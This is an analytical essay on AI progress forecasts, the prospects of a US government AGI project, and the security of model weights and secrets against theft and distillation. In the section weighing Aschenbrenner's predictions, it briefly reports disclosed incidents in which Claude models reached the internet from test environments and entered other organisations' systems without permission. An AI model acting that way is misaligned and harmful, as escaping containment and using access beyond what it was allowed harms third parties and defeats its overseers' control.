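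Combined industry figures can also mislead by showing an acceleration when no single company is growing faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about 10× a year and OpenAI 3× to 4×, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company sped up. The record for AI capability can likewise start rising faster when the fastest-improving company takes the lead.

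The 2026 data therefore show faster progress, probably with some help from AI, but one year is too short to show that the acceleration is self-reinforcing. The next year should be more informative. If progress continues at its new pace, the public record will rise by about another 20 points, to roughly 194, by November 2027. If progress returns to the earlier trend, the record would be near 188. If the acceleration is already self-reinforcing, the record should go well past 200.

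## How far governments have become involved

If AI speeds up its own development, officials will have less time to decide how to respond. Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project is not based on a trendline, so checking it requires a scale for measuring government involvement and a record of what governments have done.

### Degrees of involvement

Much of the debate is about nationalisation, in which a government takes ownership of a company or industry. But a government can also fund AI development, decide which models to build, or control who may use them, and some of this doesn't require ownership.

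| Degree | Who pays | Who decides what to build | Who owns the models | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Company; the state pays for what it uses | Company | Company | Company, through its contracts |
| Voluntary agreement | Company | Company, after talking to officials | Company | Company |
| Mandatory testing or licensing, including export licences | Company | Company, within legal limits | Company | The state can block a release or sale |
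| Equity stake | Investors, including the state | Company, with the state as a shareholder | Company, partly state-owned | Company |
| Contractor-style joint venture | Mostly the state | The state | Companies, or companies and the state together | The state |
| Nationalisation | The state | The state | The state | The state |

The order is approximate because an equity stake gives a government more ownership than a licensing law does, but often less power. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that the US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. That doesn't mean officials choose which chips Intel makes.

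The column showing who decides what to build is the most important one for Aschenbrenner's prediction. A licensing law can stop a company from releasing a model, but the company still chooses what to train. In a state-led project, the government makes that choice, whoever formally owns the company.

Governments can also gain control through many smaller measures, an approach that *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) calls soft nationalisation. The paper lists 13 groups of measures and gives American precedents for many of them. For example, nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power plants, and in 2008 the government took a role in running the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Cheng and Katzke expected officials to combine these measures as security concerns grew, and to nationalise AI companies only as a last resort.

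*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the opposite extreme, a single government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at all cognitive work. Even this wouldn't require the government to buy any companies, because nobody else could train a comparable model if the project took most of the computing power needed for frontier training.

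### What Aschenbrenner predicted

The prediction appears in *The Project*, the fourth part of *Situational Awareness*. By 2027 or 2028, Aschenbrenner writes, "we'll get some form of government AGI project". He expects events to unfold roughly as follows:

1. Around 2025 or 2026, AI earns large technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving.
2. At some point AI gives its first frightening demonstrations, perhaps by helping novices make bioweapons or by hacking critical systems on its own.
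3. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.
4. Between late 2026 and 2028, the project gets under way. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location, and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power.

Aschenbrenner thinks outright nationalisation is possible but expects something subtler. AI companies might work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. The leading developers might also agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). On the scale above, this is a contractor-style joint venture. He also thinks a government project is necessary, partly for security, but he presents his prediction as a claim about what officials will do. He calls the project inevitable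 and gives no probability.

The prediction rests mainly on two analogies, one of which is the US response to Covid. In late February 2020 Aschenbrenner could see that Covid was spreading exponentially, while New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

The other analogy is the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the government set up an advisory committee on uranium, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the money took months to arrive. British officials concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored their report for months. The full-scale effort began that December.

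These cases show that a slow government can change course suddenly, but not how often this happens, because Aschenbrenner chose two cases in which it did. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises about investment, capability and military importance but disputes that a state takeover follows. It compares AI to electricity, aerospace and the internet. In reply, a reader defends the nuclear analogy, arguing that enriching uranium was a difficult step that governments could monitor, and that building a giant training cluster may be another. The reader also distinguishes involvement by the military and intelligence services, which seems hard to avoid, from a full project, which requires much more.

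The Covid response is also an awkward precedent for a government takeover. The government spent heavily and closed much of the economy, but it got its vaccines through contracts with companies that stayed private.

Neither analogy gives a date for a government AI project. The bomb project began a little over two years after Einstein's letter, but the analogy doesn't establish which event in AI corresponds to the letter. If that event was an official commission's call for a Manhattan-style programme in November 2024, the government project would begin around the start of 2027. If it was the White House's agreement with AI companies in September 2026, the project would begin around the end of 2028.

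### What would count as failure

Phrases like "some form of" make the prediction hard to disprove. A prediction market, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, sets stricter conditions. The project must be mainly a matter of national security and must spend a trillion dollars on compute before the market closes. The spending condition seems too strict, because spending that much at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would take about eight years. A commenter on the same market thinks the prediction is already coming true because the government is getting technology companies to buy a lot of chips and energy, but that test is too loose, since almost any industrial policy would pass it.

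A fairer test of Aschenbrenner's prediction would be whether, by the end of 2028, the US government chooses which frontier models to train and controls who can use them. If the leading companies still choose for themselves, the prediction fails, even if they are subject to strict testing laws. Aschenbrenner can hardly count regulation as a success, since he dismisses licensing and safety standards as a "category error". Most of the period his prediction covers is still to come, so the record up to December 2026 can show only whether events are moving in the direction he predicted.

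### What a national project could buy

*Situational Awareness* estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of US GDP at their peaks, or around $100 billion a year today. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project's peak at $122 billion in today's terms, but uses 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion, for the Apollo era, probably because its Apollo-era figure covers all of NASA's spending.

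Companies' AI investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about eight times the Manhattan figure and four times the NASA figure. This weakens the historical comparison. In 1942 the government alone was paying for a bomb, so it decided what to build. A government that spent the same share of GDP on AI today would be a minority investor. To take charge, it would have to spend far more than either precedent, as Aschenbrenner expects, or use legal powers over the companies.

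Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the government could mount if it did take charge. They assumed that it would pool private computing resources and that investment would reach the Apollo-era share of GDP for three years. Of that money, 80% would buy hardware, and each dollar would buy 30% more computing every year. The run would last 100 days and use 40% of the chips' peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit. With 2.2e10 FLOP per second for each dollar of hardware at the start, that gives

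0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2e10 × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP

A second estimate, based on projected Nvidia sales to US customers, gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3e29 FLOP. The FLOP figure looks too high, because at 40% of peak those chips would do only about 1.9e29 FLOP in 100 days. That corrected figure is very close to the headline estimate of a 2e29 FLOP run by the end of 2027, about two years before the 2030 date by which Epoch AI had judged a run of that size feasible. Most of the money need not come from the government, since the sales projection implies that private buyers would spend about as much anyway. Pooling the chips without any extra spending would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year.

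Berg and Ho's estimate for electricity seems too low. They calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, or 0.27 kW each. At the 0.45 kW each that Meta's Hyperion site should use, the cluster would need 12 GW, more than five times the power of the largest site under construction. Berg and Ho argued that the government could get power quickly by ordering suppliers to put the project first, and noted that developers planned 8.8 GW of new gas plants for 2027. Spreading the run across several sites would make the power easier to supply.

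Berg and Ho did not predict a project. They warned that a war over Taiwan might cause one but would also cut off the chip supply. They also warned that developers need time for test runs before such a large jump in scale. Their date assumed that spending would start in 2025. No such project has begun, but companies have kept buying chips, and the world should have about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. A government that wanted 27 million could now find them, but they are scattered among many owners and sites, so its main difficulty would be gaining control of them and connecting them.

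### Calls for a project and programmes that resemble one

The table places the main US actions since 2024 on the scale.

| Date | Action | Degree of involvement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Commission recommends a Manhattan-style programme | Contractor-style, but only a proposal |
| January 2025 | Stargate | Private investment with political support |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | State-led, but for science rather than frontier models |
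| February 2026 onwards | Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | Customer, with threats of compulsion |
| June 2026 | Executive order on early access to models | Voluntary agreement |
| Mid-2026 | Restriction on Claude Fable 5 | Temporary control of access |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary agreement |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips | Export licensing |

The clearest official call for a project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* quotes a further recommendation to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority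 in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill DX-rated orders first.

This proposal is close to what Aschenbrenner had described five months earlier, although the commission didn't ask the companies to merge. Others also took up the idea. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), for example, cited the risk of Chinese espionage. But two years later Congress has not created the programme.

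Stargate is privately funded, although President Trump announced it at the White House. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (January 2025), OpenAI named itself, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX as the first equity investors, and said the venture intended to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. That averages $125 billion a year for a single AI company's use, about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak. The government gave the venture political support but gained no say over what OpenAI trains.

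Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (November 2025) directed the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI, and compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Government officials run the project, but its purpose is to use AI for scientific research, and it leaves the leading companies free to develop frontier models as they choose. It would count towards Aschenbrenner's prediction only if it grew into an effort to build the most capable models.

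### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious conflict between the US government and an AI company began over a contract. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* says Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating a $200 million deal. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for most purposes, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

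Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept them, and the company refused on 26 February.

The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Within hours OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

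Claw Times, citing The Atlantic, reports that Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic hand over its technology on the government's terms. That would have moved the dispute much further up the scale. Instead, the government stopped buying from Anthropic and tried to make others stop too.

The courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of two designations as unlawful retaliation. Lin wrote that invoking national security doesn't entitle officials to punish people who criticise them, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic even though it called the company a danger. A week later a Pentagon official said Anthropic was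 still a supply-chain risk, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

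The contract was tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue, so the government's leverage came mostly from its power over everyone else who works with the military. Reuters reports that Anthropic estimated its lost business at billions of dollars. If the appeals ruling stands, the government can make refusal expensive, but it still can't make a company build what it wants. By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk. A government on the way to taking over frontier AI would probably not remove one of the leading developers from its own systems. But the dispute gave officials a reason to want more power than a customer has the next time a company refuses.

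### Early access and a blocked model

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require developers of large models to share their safety-test results with the federal government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls this the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that restored some of the government's access to AI models without making it mandatory again. According to the Cairo Review, the order rejects licensing and sets up a voluntary 30-day process through which companies can give the government a model for classified testing before release. Several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect this access even though the process is voluntary. A company that depends on the government for power, permits and chips may find that expectation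 hard to ignore.

The government went further with Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, ordering a temporary restriction on access because officials believed that users could bypass its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted them to the problem. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and didn't justify such a broad measure. The Cairo Review argues that the episode left it unclear who has authority to decide whether a model is safe to release, and expects the confusion to lead to a more formal review process.

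The restriction is better evidence for growing state control than the Anthropic contract dispute, because it affected what the public could use. But it was temporary, and Anthropic was selling a newer public version, Fable 5.2, by November. It also applied to a finished model, and officials didn't decide what Anthropic could train.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't necessarily mean a project like Aschenbrenner's.

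The accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls for four layers of checks on frontier models. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should assess it independently, and a committee of the board should oversee both and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal requirements, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

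The pledges originally had no deadlines, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies and the administration have since agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before that auditor has examined anything.

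Aschenbrenner had pointed to the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 as a model for how they might merge. The accord follows that model in form, but it leaves the six companies separate and makes each responsible for checking itself. Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the computing power that a joint venture would need, did not sign it.

One sign of a stronger national-security role is the leadership of the task force that agreed the dates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who defended the designation of Anthropic. So far, though, they have been negotiating over auditors and board meetings, according to Stan's account.

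### Export controls and foreign governments

Export law gives the US government more binding power than any of these agreements. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Earlier controls restricted chip exports, but Chinese developers could still rent the chips in other countries. The new rule lets officials decide who may use American chips abroad, but it doesn't affect what American companies train at home.

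On 16 October China published its own draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict deploying certain models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. It would also exempt technology that is already public.

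China's government has much more power over private companies than the American government does, but it hasn't used that power to merge them. The Cairo Review calls its approach "state steering". Officials influence companies through model registration, security reviews, procurement and the allocation of computing power, and leave them in private hands because a takeover could drive away researchers and slow the work. *AI 2027* predicted that China would try to consolidate its AI projects in mid-2026, but that prediction failed, which is consistent with state steering.

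Aschenbrenner expected the United States to form a coalition of democracies that would pool resources, as Britain and the United States did for the atomic bomb. Diplomacy has so far focused on rules. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios. In November Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement included this.

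On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, which Britain would promote during its G20 presidency in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). If other countries accept it, the compact would be a voluntary agreement between governments, and companies would still build the models.

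### A project or a bargain

The US government has gained influence over who can use advanced AI through export licences, early testing and the restriction on Fable 5. But it has no power to decide what the leading companies build, and it pays for only a small part of their work. This looks much more like regulation and bargaining than the early stages of a state-led project.

Aschenbrenner's account of what would cause a government project has also held up less well than his compute forecasts. He thought a demonstration of AI hacking on its own might help convince Washington. Something quite close to this happened in 2026. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI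 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls these the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet and describes the accord as Washington's response. The alarm therefore came roughly when Aschenbrenner expected, but it led to voluntary audits rather than a project. The incidents may have been too mild to count, since none was comparable to an attack on a power grid.

Cheng and Katzke's forecast fits the record better. They expected many separate measures instead of a single project, and the government has used contracts, testing, export rules and informal pressure. But their forecast was easier to satisfy, because almost any new measure would count. Control has also grown less steadily than they suggested, since the 2023 reporting rule is no longer in force and the 2026 order made testing voluntary.

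More direct control is under discussion. The Cairo Review reports that in early June Trump expressed interest in public equity stakes in leading AI companies, and that a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The article predicts that private companies will come to resemble defence contractors, with security clearances, mandatory reporting and an obligation to put the government first in a crisis. It lists four developments that could lead the US government to intervene further: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough.

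Aschenbrenner's prediction would be hard to judge if AI companies worked as defence contractors. He would be wrong if they mostly sold their own models and gave the government priority in emergencies, but right if officials set the goals of the largest training runs. A project directed by officials in this way seems possible by the end of 2028 but unlikely without a crisis, because Congress would have to fund it or officials would have to defend the use of emergency powers in court. An appropriation of more than $100 billion a year for frontier training, on the scale of the Manhattan Project, would be strong evidence that the government had changed course.

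## The claim that only a state can keep AI secure

One argument for a government project doesn't depend on how officials react to AI. If companies can't protect their models from foreign spies, a government that wants to keep its country's lead may have to do it for them. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues roughly as follows:

1. The country with the most capable AI will have a decisive military advantage.
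2. China and other rival states will therefore make stealing that AI a top priority.
3. A private company can't stop a leading intelligence agency that is willing to pay any price.
4. Only a government has the legal powers and the expertise to do so.
5. The US government must therefore take over the protection of frontier AI, which more or less means running the project.

The claim about military power is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet. If it is wrong, ordinary commercial security may be enough. The other steps in the argument are about spying and security, where there is already some evidence. That evidence is much stronger support for the claim that companies can't yet stop a determined state than for a government takeover.

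### Weights and secrets

A spy could steal a finished model's weights or the algorithmic secrets used to train it. Anyone with enough chips to run the model could use the weights at once. The secrets can improve every later model too, but only for a developer with the compute, data and engineers to train one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training on people's ratings. A rival that had learned this method before its publication could have made all its own models much more useful.

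Weights are easier to contain than training methods because they are so large. Suppose a company's hardware lets no more than 100 kilobytes a second leave the system that holds a one-terabyte model. Copying the whole model would take nearly four months, while a 20-page description of how to train it would get out in about half a second. An employee can also carry a method in their head. Few employees need to copy the weights, but many researchers have to know the methods to do their jobs.

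Aschenbrenner still thinks algorithmic secrets can be protected. He estimates that only dozens of people at a company need to know how to implement a given breakthrough. He compares AI companies to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could give away the key ideas in an hour's conversation.

Weights and secrets also need protection at different times. Aschenbrenner accepts that stealing GPT-4 would not have helped China much. His worst case is that China steals a model that can do AI research just before the model starts to speed up its own development, because China could then automate research too and erase the American lead. Secrets need protection years earlier, since today's discoveries go into future models. He thought in 2024 that this protection was already overdue.

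### Five levels of protection

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, later consulted 20 experts and made a matching scale for algorithmic insights, their term for secrets of this kind.

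| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical protection for weights | Typical extra protection for algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and encryption where practical | Monitoring for intruders |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on guarded servers, with a log of all sensitive access | Only teams that need sensitive research see it |
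| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Staff use weights only through restricted software | Formal compartments and monitoring of staff |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, with limits on output built into hardware | Encryption between compartments, shielded rooms and travel rules |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | A completely isolated network and security equal to that for top-secret material | Isolated buildings, cleared staff and no remote work |

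Each level includes everything below it. Protecting secrets also requires suitable protection for the weights, which can reveal some of the methods behind them. A company can still choose a different level for each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

The same intelligence agency could be the attacker at level 4 or level 5, depending on how much priority it gives the operation. RAND describes level 4 attacks as operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, and level 5 attacks as the handful it most wants to succeed. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on frontier AI being a target of that handful. In 2024 he thought China's leaders probably did not yet give AI that priority, which he called the "saving grace" on security.

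The two highest levels are also the least certain. Some of RAND's experts thought the measures at level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. They agreed much more about levels 1 and 2.

Companies disclose little about their defences, so outsiders can only estimate how secure they are. Aschenbrenner thought Google DeepMind might have the best security of any AI company, but reported that in 2024 it placed itself at the lowest of its own five levels. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought many developers had probably implemented levels 1 and 2, and compared level 3 to what security-conscious defence contractors already do. A reasonable guess is that the leading companies are at level 2 or partway to level 3. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible for anyone.

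### What the highest level would cost

It is hard to estimate what level 5 would cost because companies would need equipment that nobody had built when RAND described it, including specialised hardware that runs a model for users without exposing its weights. But money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. One per cent of the roughly $1 trillion that companies are investing in AI in 2026 would be $10 billion, more than twice the $3.7 billion that the Pentagon budgeted for cyber operations in 2020.

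Time is a bigger problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that building and accrediting isolated facilities can take years. Government background checks can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). If all this takes three years, a company that starts now will finish at the end of 2029, well after OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. A government that took over in 2028 could put its own orders first, but it would still have to build the facilities and vet the staff. These delays are a good reason to start early, whether a company or the government is in charge.

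Level 5 could also slow research, though how much depends on what it protects. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the weights of the full frontier model. Only small groups would therefore have to work in isolation. This argument is convincing for weights but much less so for secrets, because researchers themselves need to know the best methods.

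The level 5 measures for secrets, which Nevo helped write, are much harder on staff. Researchers couldn't work remotely, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

Recruitment would also suffer. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, predicted that top engineers would join a startup instead if the government told them to live in rural North Dakota. By one measure, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them might not pass the background checks.

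Aschenbrenner replies that a 10% slowdown is worth accepting, because keeping 90% of the speed of American research as a national advantage is better than keeping none because China steals everything at once. Over two years, a 10% slowdown loses 2.4 months of progress, so secrecy is worthwhile if it keeps China more than 2.4 months further behind than it would otherwise be. If level 5 halved the speed of research, the loss would be a full year. That is longer than most recent estimates of the whole American lead, so secrecy would have to lengthen the lead greatly just to make up for the lost progress.

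His comparison also assumes that secrecy prevents all theft and that without it China gets everything. In practice, secrecy would prevent only some theft, and China would get only some of the secrets without it. The case for levels 2 and 3 is therefore very strong, since they stop many attackers without hindering research much, but the case for level 5 depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

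### The prediction of a leak

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. He expected the breakthroughs to come from work on reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which would let developers keep improving their models after they ran short of human text.

He was right about where the progress would come from. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, in January 2025. So China had a version of what was probably the most important new method well before the deadline. It is much less clear that anyone leaked the method, because a method can reach a rival in several ways.

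| Route | Example | Would better security stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by an employee | The Google case described below | Often; level 3 is meant to |
| Leaked weights | Models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024 | Often |
| Hiring | ByteDance's offers to Google's Gemini researchers | Only with limits on where staff may work |
| Published research | The Chinchilla rule | No, unless companies stop publishing |
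| Independent discovery | Possibly reasoning training | No |
| Distillation | Accusations against six Chinese companies | Not by itself, if the model is on sale |

The clearest case of alleged theft is that of a former Google engineer, whom the Justice Department indicted in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Aschenbrenner dates the theft to 2022 or 2023 and notes that Google didn't immediately detect it. The case is good evidence that insiders are a danger even at a company with strong security, but it doesn't count as a successful prediction because the theft happened before he made his forecast.

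The two weight leaks also came too early. RAND cites them as cases where outsiders obtained one of the most capable models of its time, but doesn't attribute either leak to a foreign government.

The US government's main public accusations since then have concerned distillation, not stolen weights or training code. Chinese hacking continues, but an August 2026 warning, FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), is about a group with other targets, so it provides little evidence of how well AI companies are protected.

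A lack of public cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened. RAND notes that state hackers often go undetected for years, and several of its experts said that most of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. If one theft in five became public within two years, finding no public case would lower the odds of a theft by just a fifth. But suspicions of theft, such as the one Aschenbrenner quotes from the investor Marc Andreessen, aren't evidence either. Andreessen thought China was downloading all American AI research every night, but he called this an assumption.

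The spread of reasoning models can also be explained simply, without spying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use them as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Once OpenAI had shown that a model could do much better by thinking longer, every rival knew the approach was worth trying. DeepSeek then published how it had trained its own model, which made the method available to everyone.

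Hiring is hard to classify because engineers bring years of experience to a new job, and their general skill is hard to separate from their former employer's secrets. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

The prediction that China would soon have the new methods was therefore right, but the public record doesn't show that the methods leaked. Whether they leaked matters to the security argument because stronger security would have done little to stop a rival from copying an idea it could see working.

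### Distillation

The best-documented transfer of American AI to China is distillation, or training a model on another's outputs. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

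Anthropic had already made similar accusations against Chinese companies in February, and the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, singled out Moonshot in July, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Moonshot denies using American models to train Kimi K3, Egypt Independent reports. China's embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

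The agencies' account is detailed enough to take seriously, but part of it can't be right as written. They say DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but distillation from GPT-5 can't explain how DeepSeek caught up in January 2025.

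The word "core" also needs qualifying. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.03% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used to train Qwen3-8B. That is too little to replace pre-training, but it could help a great deal in post-training, where developers need far fewer examples but of high quality. Distillation can therefore save a company a lot of research, but the company may still need large amounts of its own compute.

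Distillation matters to the security argument mainly because it requires neither the weights nor the company's secret methods. The developer only needs access to the finished model, which American companies sell to the public. A company could therefore lose some of its lead this way however well it guarded its weights. Nevo also said in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract sensitive information from it.

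A state-led project could avoid the problem by refusing to sell its best models, but it would then lose the revenue that pays for much of their development. The agencies proposed much more modest measures, none of which requires a change of ownership. They asked companies to detect suspicious use, change their responses to suspected distillers, and share information with one another and the government.

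### What a short Chinese lag can show

Chinese models are quite close behind American ones, as one would expect if Chinese companies had stolen the best American methods. According to Gordon (2026) in Fortune, Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and said it performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model.

Independent estimates of the gap vary. The Decoder reports that Ball, who now works at OpenAI, thought K3 matched the best public models of the first quarter of 2026 at agentic coding, which implies a lag of three and a half to six and a half months. Analysts cited by TrendForce said K3 had helped cut the gap from months to weeks. Neither estimate measures performance across many tasks, and a model can be weeks behind at coding but much further behind at other tasks.

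Aschenbrenner thought American companies would by default be years ahead if they kept their secrets, with an advantage worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. A gap of a few months is shorter than that, but it doesn't show that China stole those secrets. Distillation, published research, hiring, independent discovery and ordinary algorithmic progress would also shorten the gap. At 16× a year, the lower of MIRI's two average rates of algorithmic progress, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about ten months to match what the leader can do now.

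American developers have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead is probably longer than a comparison of public models suggests. An unpublished technique in a Chinese model would be stronger evidence of theft if its makers could not have inferred it from how American models behave. Moonshot released K3's weights, so outsiders can examine its design, but the weights reveal only part of how Moonshot trained it.

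Chinese companies' shortage of chips is another reason to doubt that secrets are all that matters. In Scientific American, an expert named Chan says that American export controls have limited Chinese developers' compute and that the developers "talk about it all the time". TrendForce reports that users found K3 noticeably slower than leading American models.

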